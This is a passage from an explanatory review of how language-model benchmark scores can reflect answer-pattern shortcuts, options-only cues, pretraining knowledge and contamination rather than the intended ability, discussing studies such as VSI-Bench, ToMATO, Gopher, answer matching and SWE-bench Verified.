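The score without task training reflects what the model can answer from general knowledge, such as the rough height of a refrigerator, plus lucky guesses. The difference between that score and the score after training shows how much the model gains from patterns that the questions share. Since the same model takes both tests without pictures, better vision can't explain a gain.

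The table gives the results from the 2026 revision. For multiple-choice questions, the Qwen score is the average probability the model gives to the right option. For questions that ask for a number, it measures how close the answer is. GPT-4o's figures are the percentage of multiple-choice questions it got right without pictures, so they aren't directly comparable with Qwen's.

| Benchmark | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained | Difference | GPT-4o, untrained |
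|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (rooms shown in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench (objects in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME (videos of many kinds) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMStar (chosen to require vision) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| MMMU (questions from many academic subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use question templates, which leave strong patterns in the answers. The answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench is "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one. A model that hasn't been trained on these questions is unlikely to have learned these patterns.

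Training made no clear difference on MMMU. The score fell slightly by one measure and rose by 5.4 points when Brown, Yang and colleagues counted right answers instead of using probabilities. Yet GPT-4o got 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions right without seeing the images. Brown, Yang and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pretraining, which a model still has in a zero-shot test. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the questions before, and this experiment can't rule that out.

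Testing a model without pictures is a common check, but doing this only before task training would not have revealed the problem in VSI-Bench. Before training, Qwen scored 25.5 percent on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, almost the same as on MMStar. After training, it gained 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar.

Part of a gain can also come from learning the answer format. On CV-Bench, the model without task training often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter. Brown, Yang and colleagues gave such answers the score of a random guess. If they had counted them as wrong, the gain would have been 18.4 points instead of 13.1, and the extra 5.3 points would have come only from the model learning to answer with a letter.

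A model could also learn about a room from one VSI-Bench question and use this to answer another, because several questions can be about the same room. When the researchers kept all questions about a room in the same part of the data, the gain was still 17.0 points. A small gain is harder to interpret, because a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen missed.

They also trained a model that does see the videos, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions made with the same templates about other rooms. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7 to 57.1 percent with the videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 percent without them. The advantage from seeing the videos grew by only 1.6 points, so little of the improvement is evidence of a better understanding of space. No test question was in the training data, so a developer could produce this kind of gain just by training on similar material.

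### Telling real learning from shortcuts

Training on a task can teach a model the task, and one way to check whether it has is to test the trained model on other datasets that require the same ability. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. A typical question is where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are.

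The researchers first searched eight datasets for shortcuts. A language model proposed simple rules, and the researchers flagged a dataset if a rule beat both guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 points. They also flagged datasets in which surface features, such as the length of an option, were closely tied to the right answer. They flagged four of the eight: ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM. In Hi-ToM, one rule gets 95 percent of the questions right. The rule answers with the object's location when the first person named in the chain of beliefs leaves the scene, and ignores everyone else's beliefs.

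They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, in two main ways. In supervised training, the model learns to give the right answers directly. In reinforcement training, it writes out its reasoning and gets a reward when the final answer is right. The table gives accuracies in percent. OpenToM and ToMATO are among the datasets that passed the check.

| Training | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | ToMATO |
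|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 43.6 | 67.5 |
| Supervised, on ExploreToM | 95.8 | 34.2 | – |
| Reinforcement, on ExploreToM | 94.3 | 35.3 | – |
| Supervised, on OpenToM | 63.5 | – | 56.8 |
| Reinforcement, on OpenToM | 71.0 | – | 70.4 |

Training on ExploreToM raised the model's score on that dataset by more than 30 points and lowered its score on Hi-ToM by 8 to 9 points. Zhong, Lai and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned shortcuts and that such training can do harm. The claim about shortcuts is well supported, since a real improvement in theory of mind should have raised both scores. The harm is less certain because Hi-ToM is itself one of the flagged datasets, so the lower score may only mean that ExploreToM's shortcuts give wrong answers on Hi-ToM.

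Reinforcement training on OpenToM gave different results. It raised the OpenToM score from 46.4 to 89.1 percent and also raised the scores on both other datasets tested. The gain on ToMATO is the better evidence of real learning because ToMATO passed the check for shortcuts, but that gain was only 2.9 points. Supervised training raised the OpenToM score almost as much, to 83.1 percent, but lowered the ToMATO score by nearly 11 points. A large gain on a dataset without known shortcuts can therefore be mostly specific to that dataset.

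The researchers also edited the OpenToM stories so that the right answer changed, for example by turning "like" into "dislike". The supervised model's accuracy fell from 83.1 to 66.0 percent, and the reinforcement-trained model's fell from 89.1 to 81.2 percent. Some of the edits left the right answer unclear, which accounts for part of the reinforcement-trained model's drop. The untrained model scored about the same on both versions, 45 and 46 percent, but it was already wrong more than half the time on the original stories.

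## Shortcuts that remain in zero-shot tests

A model that has never trained on a benchmark can't have learned which answers go with the benchmark's cues. It can still do well without the intended ability if general knowledge links a cue to the answer, if pretraining made it favor certain answers, or if the prompt contains a misleading pattern.

### Common-sense answers without the question

Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, ran a partial-input test on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, without any task training. They used four multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and scored each option by its log-probability per token, once after the question and once without the question for the partial-input test.

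In one item, Tracy took Jesse's students on a field trip and paid for everyone, and the question is what Tracy is like. Without the question, Gopher's choice depends only on how probable the phrases "giving", "selfish" and "very generous" are on their own. The table gives the results in percent.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only | With the question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 25 | 57.0 | 79.1 | 22.1 |
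| PIQA (how to do a practical task) | 50 | 73.2 | 80.5 | 7.3 |
| Social IQa (motives and feelings) | 33 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 13.9 |
| WinoGrande (whom or what a sentence means) | 50 | 50.8 | 71.1 | 20.3 |

On PIQA, Gopher picked the right solution nearly three quarters of the time without being shown the goal. Option length can't explain this, because always choosing the longest option did about as well as guessing. The right options must be more ordinary text than the wrong ones. In HellaSwag, many of the machine-written wrong endings are strange. In PIQA, people wrote both solutions, but a wrong one may describe something that would be a bad idea for almost any purpose. Rejecting it takes some knowledge of the world, so the options-only score may partly reflect real common sense, but it doesn't reflect the ability to match a method to a goal, which is the actual task.

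Larger models also did better on the options-only test. From the smallest model (44 million parameters) to Gopher, the normal HellaSwag score rose by 51 points and the options-only score by 31. On PIQA, the increases were 18 and 13 points. A larger model's higher zero-shot score on these two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. On WinoGrande, the normal score rose by 20 points and the options-only score by only 2.

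Hoffmann and colleagues recommend comparing the normal score with the options-only score. The difference is more useful than the normal score alone, but it has less room to grow on benchmarks with strong cues. A perfect model could add only 26.8 points to the options-only score on PIQA, but 63.7 on Social IQa. Gopher gained 27 percent of the possible points on PIQA and 22 percent on Social IQa, so by this measure the question helped it slightly more on PIQA.

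### Options-only prompts

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 on HellaSwag, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and the harder part of ARC, without showing them the questions. The prompt listed all four options, so the models could compare them, and asked for the letter of the right one. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always giving the most common correct letter. LLaMA got 58.5 percent on HellaSwag, 33 points more than this baseline.

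These were few-shot tests, with 5 to 25 solved examples in the prompt, so the models could have picked up some cues from them. However, Gopher got nearly the same HellaSwag score with no examples.

Balepur and colleagues checked whether the models had memorized the answers. They showed the models each question with four copies of the right answer, with four empty options, or with no options, so that a model could find the right letter only by remembering it. The models rarely beat the baseline, so memorized letters don't explain the options-only scores. But a model might remember the text of a right answer without its letter, for example from a web page that discusses the question. This would help with the options-only prompt but not with the three controls.

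The next experiment tested whether single options give themselves away, as an option with the word "always" might. The models judged each option separately as true or false. To make the results comparable with normal multiple choice, the researchers gave each item a score:

- 0.25 if the model called every option false, since it would then have to guess
- 0 if it called the right option false and at least one other option true
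- 1/k if it called k options true and the right one was among them

On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they judged options one at a time than when the prompt showed all four. They therefore seem to have used relations between the options, such as one even number among three odd ones. But the scores may also have been lower because judging single options is an unfamiliar task. Falcon did so badly at this task that the researchers left the model out of the comparison. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with single options, which fits the idea that models can recognize strange endings without comparing them to the other options.

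### Guessing the question: cheating or reasoning?

A good student can sometimes work out an exam question from its answer options alone. Balepur and colleagues asked the models to write a question that fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as the options-only prompt, and on HellaSwag it gave higher accuracy for three of the four models.

The invented questions carried useful information, since accuracy fell in 11 of 12 cases when the researchers replaced them with random questions from the test set. The two-step method and the options-only prompt agreed only moderately on which items they answered correctly. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement) averaged 0.32. The models therefore probably do more than guess the question when they see only the options.

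The researchers also compared 100 of the questions LLaMA generated for ARC with the original questions. A person with access to Google then answered LLaMA's questions by choosing from the options, splitting the credit if several options fit.

| LLaMA's question | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Means the same as the original | 28 | 1.00 |
| Different, but answerable from the options | 57 | 0.29 |
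| Not answerable from the options | 15 | 0.00 |

The total is about 45 points out of 100, well above the 25 expected from guessing. The 72 questions that didn't match the original contributed about 17 points, slightly below the 18 expected from guessing, so the whole advantage in this sample came from the recovered questions.

Balepur and colleagues regard recovering a question from its answer options as impressive reasoning, and argue that a high options-only score shouldn't simply count as evidence of superficial shortcuts. In one case, LLaMA generated a question about what happens if demand for lumber is high and the supply of trees is low. The original question was about how logging companies that don't replant would affect people who need boards. Inferring such a question from the options requires some knowledge of the subject.

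However, LLaMA may have first favored the right option because it stood out, and then written a question to suit it. Its questions were usually sensible even when it answered wrongly. In most of those cases, the correct answer to its question was an option that was wrong for the original one. A recovered question could therefore result from a shortcut rather than being an alternative to one.

Working out the question from the options takes general knowledge and reasoning, so it isn't cheating if the benchmark is supposed to measure those. But if the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can answer users' questions, the options give the model help that users won't. In a normal test the model also sees the question, so it doesn't need to guess it. A high options-only score doesn't prove that the model ignores the question when it has one. Srikanth and Rudinger found something similar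 for natural language inference.

It is easier to see how a model uses the answer options when it writes out its reasoning before answering. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that such reasoning doesn't always raise accuracy when a model sees only the options. When the researchers increased the reasoning effort of GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, it wrote more, but its accuracy rose only slightly.

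The researchers checked whether the written reasoning is informative. GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its reasoning over 90 percent of the time. When the researchers planted a cue, such as a duplicated option, the models mentioned it in their reasoning. The models also usually gave the same answers with and without written reasoning. These checks make it less likely that the models were hiding a cue they relied on, but reasoning can fit an answer without having led to it, so the paper treats it as "soft evidence".

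### Answer matching

A more radical remedy is to remove the options from the test. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) propose that the tested model see only the question and write its own answer. A second language model, the matcher, receives the question, this answer and the known correct answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. The matcher doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself.

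One of their examples, from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume under certain conditions. The right option, "0", is the only one of the ten without the unit J/K, so a model could pick it as the odd one out. When Gemma 3 27B was given the question without the options, it answered 2.89 J/K, which is the change in the gas alone and leaves out the equal and opposite change in the surroundings.

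To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues measured how well each one agrees with a trusted verdict on the model's written answers. They used Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance. If P_o is the observed share of agreement, and the two gradings mark shares p and q of the answers as correct, then

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_e = ((p + q)/2)² + (1 − (p + q)/2)².

Suppose a method marks 70 percent of answers as correct, the trusted verdict marks 50 percent, and they agree on 76 percent of the items. Then P_e is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and π is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.76.

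The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest questions in MATH, where a program can check the written answers reliably.

| Grading method | π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a small Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without knowing the right one | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
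| Normal multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The option with the highest probability after the question | 0.07 |

The method in the last row is close to how researchers scored GPT-3 and Gopher in zero-shot tests. Chandak and colleagues suggest that it does so badly because the model can't write out its working. That limitation matters a lot for hard mathematics and probably less for everyday common sense.

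Two methods can also give similar total scores but grade individual items differently. Accuracy was about 50 percent when the options were judged separately and about 52 percent with answer matching, but only answer matching agreed closely with the program on which answers were right.

The comparison somewhat favors answer matching, because the trusted verdict is about written answers. If a model solves a multiple-choice item by ruling out the wrong options but can't produce the answer on its own, this counts as an error of the multiple-choice method. The low value of 0.26 therefore means that multiple choice is a poor measure of the ability to produce answers, not that three quarters of the multiple-choice results came from shortcuts.

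For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, no program can check the answers, so two of the paper's authors graded about 800 responses for each benchmark. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other. On the usable part of GPQA-Diamond, models scored over 20 percent lower without the options, and the best model reached about 60 percent. Their ranking also changed.

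Across 17 models, answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 as the grader cost no more in total than multiple choice, and with the smaller Llama-4-Scout it could cost less. Models write longer responses when they are given options, often because they first solve the problem and then go through the options if their result isn't among them. The shorter responses in answer matching saved more than it cost to grade with Llama-4-Scout.

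Answer matching can't use many multiple-choice questions, because without their options they make no sense or have several right answers. In GPQA-Diamond, 126 of the 198 questions were suitable. In MMLU-Pro, a language model first cut about 12,000 questions to 5,500, and the graders then accepted 493 of a sample of 800. This filtering made questions from law, history and psychology much rarer in MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example with a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, since a model that does well only with answer matching would arouse suspicion.

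### Familiar conclusions and favorite answers

A model can still use what it learned in pretraining when a test has no answer options. In natural language inference, a hypothesis can be true without following from the premise. "The mayor visited a museum in Paris" doesn't entail "Paris is the capital of France", but a model that recognizes the second sentence as a fact may still say it does. McKenna and colleagues (2023) found in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* that language models tend to judge inferences by whether the conclusion is familiar.

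A model can rely on a conclusion's familiarity without training on a particular dataset, and this can mislead it on any inference test. By contrast, a model can learn the strength of a cue such as "not" in SNLI only from that dataset. A researcher can check for reliance on familiarity by pairing the same familiar conclusion with a premise that supports it and with one that doesn't. A model that judges only by familiarity will give the same answer both times and get one wrong.

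Fact-recall tests have a related problem. According to *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao and colleagues, 2021), prompts for recalling facts favor the same answers whatever the subject. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 people in a birthplace test were born in London. A model that completes "was born in" with "London" for every name scores 25 percent without knowing where any of them was born. The trained prompt that made BERT answer "bishop" to every question about a person's position is an extreme case, but a handwritten prompt can have a weaker version of the same effect.

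Subtracting an answer's own probability, as Holtzman and colleagues do, can reduce this preference. For the birthplace test, that probability could be measured using the same sentence with "this person" in place of the name. If "London" is equally likely after both sentences, the name has contributed nothing. The opposite error is also possible, because London may be the right answer for someone the model knows about. A test with the same number of people from each city would show more clearly whether the model distinguishes between them.

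### Patterns in the solved examples

Solved examples in the prompt can introduce cues that a model would not get from the test item or from pretraining. Tang and colleagues found that models tend to use these cues, and that larger models have a stronger tendency to do so.

A small number of examples makes accidental patterns almost unavoidable. Take a task with two equally common labels and a feature that has nothing to do with the label, such as whether a sentence mentions a person, and suppose that half of all sentences have it. The probability that the feature matches the labels perfectly in k examples, in one direction or the other, is

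2 · (1/2)^k.

With four examples, this probability is 1 in 8, so an average of 12.5 out of 100 such features would predict the label perfectly in the prompt. With ten examples, the average falls to 0.2. Using more examples, or a different random selection for each test item, therefore helps against accidental patterns, but not against a pattern that runs through the whole dataset, because most selections will contain it.

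Leaving out the examples avoids the problem and doesn't always lower accuracy much. With 64 examples, Gopher's scores on HellaSwag and PIQA were at most 1 point higher than in zero-shot testing, and its WinoGrande score was 3.5 points higher. Social IQa had the largest increase, from 50.2 to 57.5 percent. This 7.3-point gain could come from a better understanding of the task or from cues in the examples. Hoffmann and colleagues report the options-only score only for zero-shot testing, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Running the options-only test with the same 64 examples would have helped.

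### Stories about false beliefs

Tests of theory of mind show how a zero-shot score can depend on a well-known pattern. In the classic test for children, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to her own box. A child who understands that Sally doesn't know about the move will say that Sally will look in the basket.

Some researchers concluded from high scores on such stories that large language models had acquired theory of mind without being trained for it. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, point out that one influential set of stories contained only false beliefs. A model can answer every story of the Sally type correctly by following the rule "the person thinks the object is where it was before". Psychologists have described this test in many texts, so a model could easily learn the rule in pretraining.

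Shapira and colleagues therefore wrote altered versions of the stories, following earlier work by Ullman (2023). The table gives the percentage of belief questions that two OpenAI models answered correctly. The older model is text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. A dash means the paper's text gives no exact figure.

| Version of the story | Older model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a false belief | – | 97.5 |
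| Someone tells the person that the object has moved | – | 83.3 |
| The question is about another person | 93.8 | 68.8 |
| The object is on the container, not in it | 71.4 | 0 |
| The container is transparent | 66.7 | 0 |

If the container is transparent, the person can see where the object is and has no false belief. GPT-4 answered none of these stories correctly, which is far worse than guessing between two places. This is expected from a model that follows the rule that the person will look in the old place.

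But GPT-4 didn't always name the old place. That answer is also wrong when somebody tells the person about the move, and GPT-4 got 83.3 percent of those stories right. It apparently used explicit statements that the person had been informed, but not the fact that people can see through glass. GPT-4 may match each story to a familiar plot unless the text clearly contradicts it, which would fit the results better than a rule of always naming the old place.

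The zeros are also less certain than they look. All the versions together had only 73 items of the Sally type. Models sometimes answered "both" or "none of the above", which counted as wrong. The prompt also contained one solved example from another dataset to show the answer format, so the test wasn't strictly zero-shot. Repeated runs gave similar results, which at least rules out bad luck in a single run.

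The older model did better than GPT-4 on the three lower rows. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. People seldom write stories in which nothing surprising happens, so a model trained on human text may tend to predict a mistaken belief. Training newer models to be helpful to users may also lead them to treat every detail, including a misleading label on a bag, as important. The experiments don't test either explanation.

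Total scores can hide such weaknesses even in an unaltered benchmark. On ToMi, an automatically generated set of stories like Sally's, GPT-3.5 got only 46 percent of the false-belief questions right. Its total score was much higher, although the paper reports 70 percent in one place and 81 percent in another. Many of the other questions only asked where an object was.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so Bowman's warning about citing old failures applies to them. Testing models on altered stories is still a useful method. It shows that a model can score 97.5 percent without task training and still fail completely on slightly different items, and anyone can repeat the test with a newer model.

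### Building a benchmark with fewer cues

Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid shortcut cues in their theory-of-mind benchmark, *ToMATO*. Two copies of Llama 3 70B conversed as characters with different goals and personalities. Before each remark, the speaker wrote down a thought hidden from the other character, such as what it wanted or what it believed the other felt. The questions are about these thoughts, and the wrong options are thoughts that the same character had at other points in the conversation.

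The same model generates the right and wrong options under the same instructions, so neither group should be stranger than the other. This solves a problem that SWAG and HellaSwag had. The benchmark has about 5,400 questions on 753 conversations.

Shinoda and colleagues then used the z-statistic of Gardner and colleagues to count the words in the options that occur significantly more or less often in right answers than expected. These words make up 1.16 percent of the vocabulary in ToMATO, 3.34 percent in Social IQa, 4.49 percent in FANToM and 6.04 percent in ToMBench.

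The order is encouraging for ToMATO, but the percentages are hard to interpret. A word counted as biased if its z exceeded 1.96 in either direction, which would happen by chance for about 5 percent of common words. Gardner and colleagues used a much stricter threshold to prevent this. But a word that occurs only once can never count as biased, because with four options its z is at most 1.73. A benchmark whose options contain many rare words will have a low percentage, whatever its cues are like. The count also doesn't measure cues that involve more than one word.

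Word overlap is one shortcut that remains in ToMATO. A program that picks the option with the most words in common with the question gets 36.8 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This rule needs no training data, so a model could use it in a zero-shot test. It can't explain most of the good results, since GPT-4o mini scored 73.5 percent, Llama 3.1 70B 77.9 percent and people 87.3 percent. But on questions about false beliefs, some of the smaller models did worse than the word-matching program.

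Zhong, Lai and colleagues also searched for shortcuts later, and flagged FANToM but not ToMATO. But Shinoda and colleagues admit that comparing Llama models with others on ToMATO is unfair, because a Llama model wrote the thoughts that count as right answers.

### How much disappears without task training

Zero-shot testing removes the cues that a model can learn only from the benchmark's own training set. One can estimate how much these cues help by comparing two models that choose among the options without seeing the question, one trained to do so and the other only prompted.

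Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the answer options from MMLU-Pro without the questions. Guessing would get 10 percent right. The model got 23 percent with a prompt alone, and 41 percent on new items after training on options from the same benchmark. For this model, avoiding task training would thus remove 18 of the 31 points above guessing and leave 13. MMLU-Pro includes additional wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, which may have made the right ones easier to recognize.

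Balepur and colleagues trained T5, an older model, on only the answer options in ARC and HellaSwag. On HellaSwag it reached 72.1 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for prompted LLaMA. On ARC it did no better than guessing, but the prompted models did better. The researchers conclude that the prompted models succeeded on ARC by using knowledge from pretraining rather than statistical peculiarities of the dataset. T5 may also have been too weak to find those peculiarities. If the researchers are right, however, zero-shot testing does not protect against the options-only cues in ARC.

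Selecting a subset of a dataset can make it better for testing prompted models but worse for testing models trained on it. Other researchers found that prompted models could solve up to 70 percent of HellaSwag without the beginnings of the scenes, and selected a subset, GoldenSwag, on which such prompts are less successful. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the endings alone, it scored 87 percent on HellaSwag and 93 percent on GoldenSwag. The selection had made the correct endings harder to guess from general knowledge, but it left plenty of cues that a model can learn from the dataset.

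## Whether zero-shot tests are free of training on the task

A test is zero-shot only if the model has not already trained on the dataset, and this is hard to guarantee. Developers collect pretraining text from much of the web, where most benchmarks are freely available, and many add exercises that resemble benchmark questions. Leaving solved examples out of the prompt doesn't undo any of this. The effect on the score depends on what the training data contained:

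| In the training data | What a model may have learned from it |
|---|---|
| The test items | The answers, if the data include them |
| The benchmark's own training set | The dataset's cues, the answer format, perhaps the intended ability |
| Other exercises of the same kind | The answer format, cues that many such datasets share, perhaps the intended ability |

The most direct threat to the argument for zero-shot testing is that the model may have already trained on the benchmark's own training set, which would give it the same opportunity to learn shortcuts as fine-tuning does.

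### Winograd sentences on the web

In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) searched the training texts of BERT and RoBERTa for sentences that resemble test items. For "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", a match had to contain "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy" in that order, within ten words of each other. The matches ranged from a remark about a heavy box to exact copies of the test sentence.

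The researchers then compared each model's accuracy on test items with and without a match. They had fine-tuned both models on related data, so this wasn't a zero-shot test. The table gives the results in percent.

| Test set | BERT, match | BERT, no match | RoBERTa, match | RoBERTa, no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd set | 79.2 | 69.5 | 91.7 | 85.7 |
| DPR (similar sentences by students) | 86.9 | 83.9 | 94.1 | 91.8 |
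| WinoGrande | 59.1 | 53.7 | 55.8 | 50.6 |
| KnowRef-60K | 69.6 | 67.4 | 76.1 | 76.8 |

On the three older sets, both models did better on items with a match. Emami and colleagues describe the drop without a match as significant, but some of the groups are very small. RoBERTa's 85.7 percent, for example, is 18 out of 21 sentences. Based on the published percentages and group sizes, none of the differences is larger than about 1.6 standard errors. All of them favor the matched items, so a small effect is still likely. The matched sentences may also be easier for some other reason, as Emami and colleagues acknowledge.

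An exact copy of a Winograd sentence in the training data does not help a language model much, because the pronoun is just as ambiguous in the copy. A sentence like "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy" is more useful, since "she" can only be Melissa. Learning from such sentences is hard to call cheating, because a language model is supposed to learn about the world from them.

### Coding problems with public solutions

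Contamination is worse when the training data include the answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The programmers' original fixes are on the web.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit that used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number.

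GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. If the model solved all 31 tasks from memory, that recall accounts for 6.2 points of its score. OpenAI doesn't count the tasks that each model could recite, so the audit shows contamination but doesn't measure its effect on the scores.

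The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in this conclusion, because a contaminated benchmark can make competitors look better. But OpenAI printed some of the models' answers next to the original repairs, so readers can judge these cases for themselves.

Models that can search the web may even find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports that for about 3 percent of the questions in three benchmarks, search-based systems came across the dataset with its correct answers. When the researchers blocked the website that hosted the datasets, accuracy on these questions fell by about 15 percent.

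### Training examples in the pretraining data

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) looked for signs that models in supposedly zero-shot and few-shot tests had already trained on examples of the tasks. They tested 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to models of early 2023, on 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset came out before the developers collected the model's training data, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards.

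Li and Flanigan found that models were much more likely to beat the baseline of always giving the most common label on datasets older than the models' training data. They then removed the newer datasets for which a model could write a training example when asked, which left 51 combinations of model and dataset. The model did significantly better than the baseline in only one of these.

One possible explanation is that newer datasets are harder. Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, and found that fine-tuned models did about equally well on old and new datasets. This doesn't rule out that explanation, because fine-tuned models learn what the labels mean from examples, while a zero-shot model has to infer this from the prompt. That may be harder for the newer datasets, some of which cover specialized material such as legal wills.

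Weak models also make up much of the sample. The four models with the oldest training data account for half of the 56 combinations, seven each. However, the difference between old and new datasets also appeared within individual models, so it can't be due only to the choice of models.

The direct evidence is mixed. The fine-tuning data for Vicuna, a model built on LLaMA, included 33 examples from the inference dataset RTE, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on RTE. But it also gained 10.3 points on a dataset for which the researchers found no examples. Alpaca, another model built on LLaMA, gained 24.2 points on a dataset with no known examples in its fine-tuning data. Some of these gains must therefore have causes other than training on task examples, such as an improved ability to follow instructions.

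Asking a model to write a training example is not a reliable check either. GPT-3.5 could write one for 13 of the 16 datasets, and an early version of GPT-3 for only three. A capable model might have seen such examples, but it could also make one up from a description of the task.

Datasets can also leak before publication. The makers of one financial dataset tested GPT-3 models on it while preparing their paper, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then used these inputs to update its models.

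The study shows that task contamination is likely for several models, but Li and Flanigan say they can't determine how much it raised the scores. Their result of one in 51 also doesn't apply to later models. GPT-4o mini, for example, did far better than guessing on ToMATO, a benchmark that came out after the model.

### Practice on the same kind of task

A developer can keep every benchmark item out of the training data and still prepare a model for the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge about the test when training the model. For example, developers may add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining text, or choose the mixture of texts that gives the best benchmark results. The researchers don't consider this misconduct and doubt that anyone could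 prevent it.

They compared 56 base models (models without a separate round of instruction or chat training) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those released before and after November 2023, because developers began to describe such practices in their reports around then. The main benchmarks were MMLU, which consists of exam questions, and GSM8K, which consists of mathematical word problems. The tests were few-shot, with five solved examples in each prompt.

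Newer models often train on more data, so the comparison has to take computing effort into account. The researchers estimated the number of operations C in pretraining as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They then fitted the formula

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is the accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches the threshold c, then rises at the rate α. The value of θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same pretraining effort.

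This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematical problems from two other collections. The advantage fell to 0.5 points on each benchmark, which is not statistically significant. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer models had already been trained on such tasks.

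To test this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created such a gap on purpose. Using only older models, they fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers gave both groups further training on the same data, the difference shrank to 0.6 points on both benchmarks.

### Knowing the answer and choosing the letter

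The format of MMLU explains much of the newer models' advantage. The prompt lists all the options, and the model has to pick one. For ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually leave the options out of the prompt and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them as continuations of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried both methods on all three benchmarks. The table shows the newer models' advantage in percentage points.

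| Benchmark | Options compared by probability | Options listed in the prompt | Listed, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC (harder part) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

If the newer models had memorized the test items, they should have had an advantage with both methods. They had one only when the prompt listed the options, so they were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions. An advantage on MMLU therefore doesn't necessarily mean they knew more about the exam subjects.

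The case is less clear for GSM8K, where the model writes out an answer and there are no options to rearrange. The newer models may really have been better at mathematics, and 600,000 practice problems may have taught the older ones the same skill. Fine-tuning would then remove a real difference in ability along with any difference in familiarity with the test.

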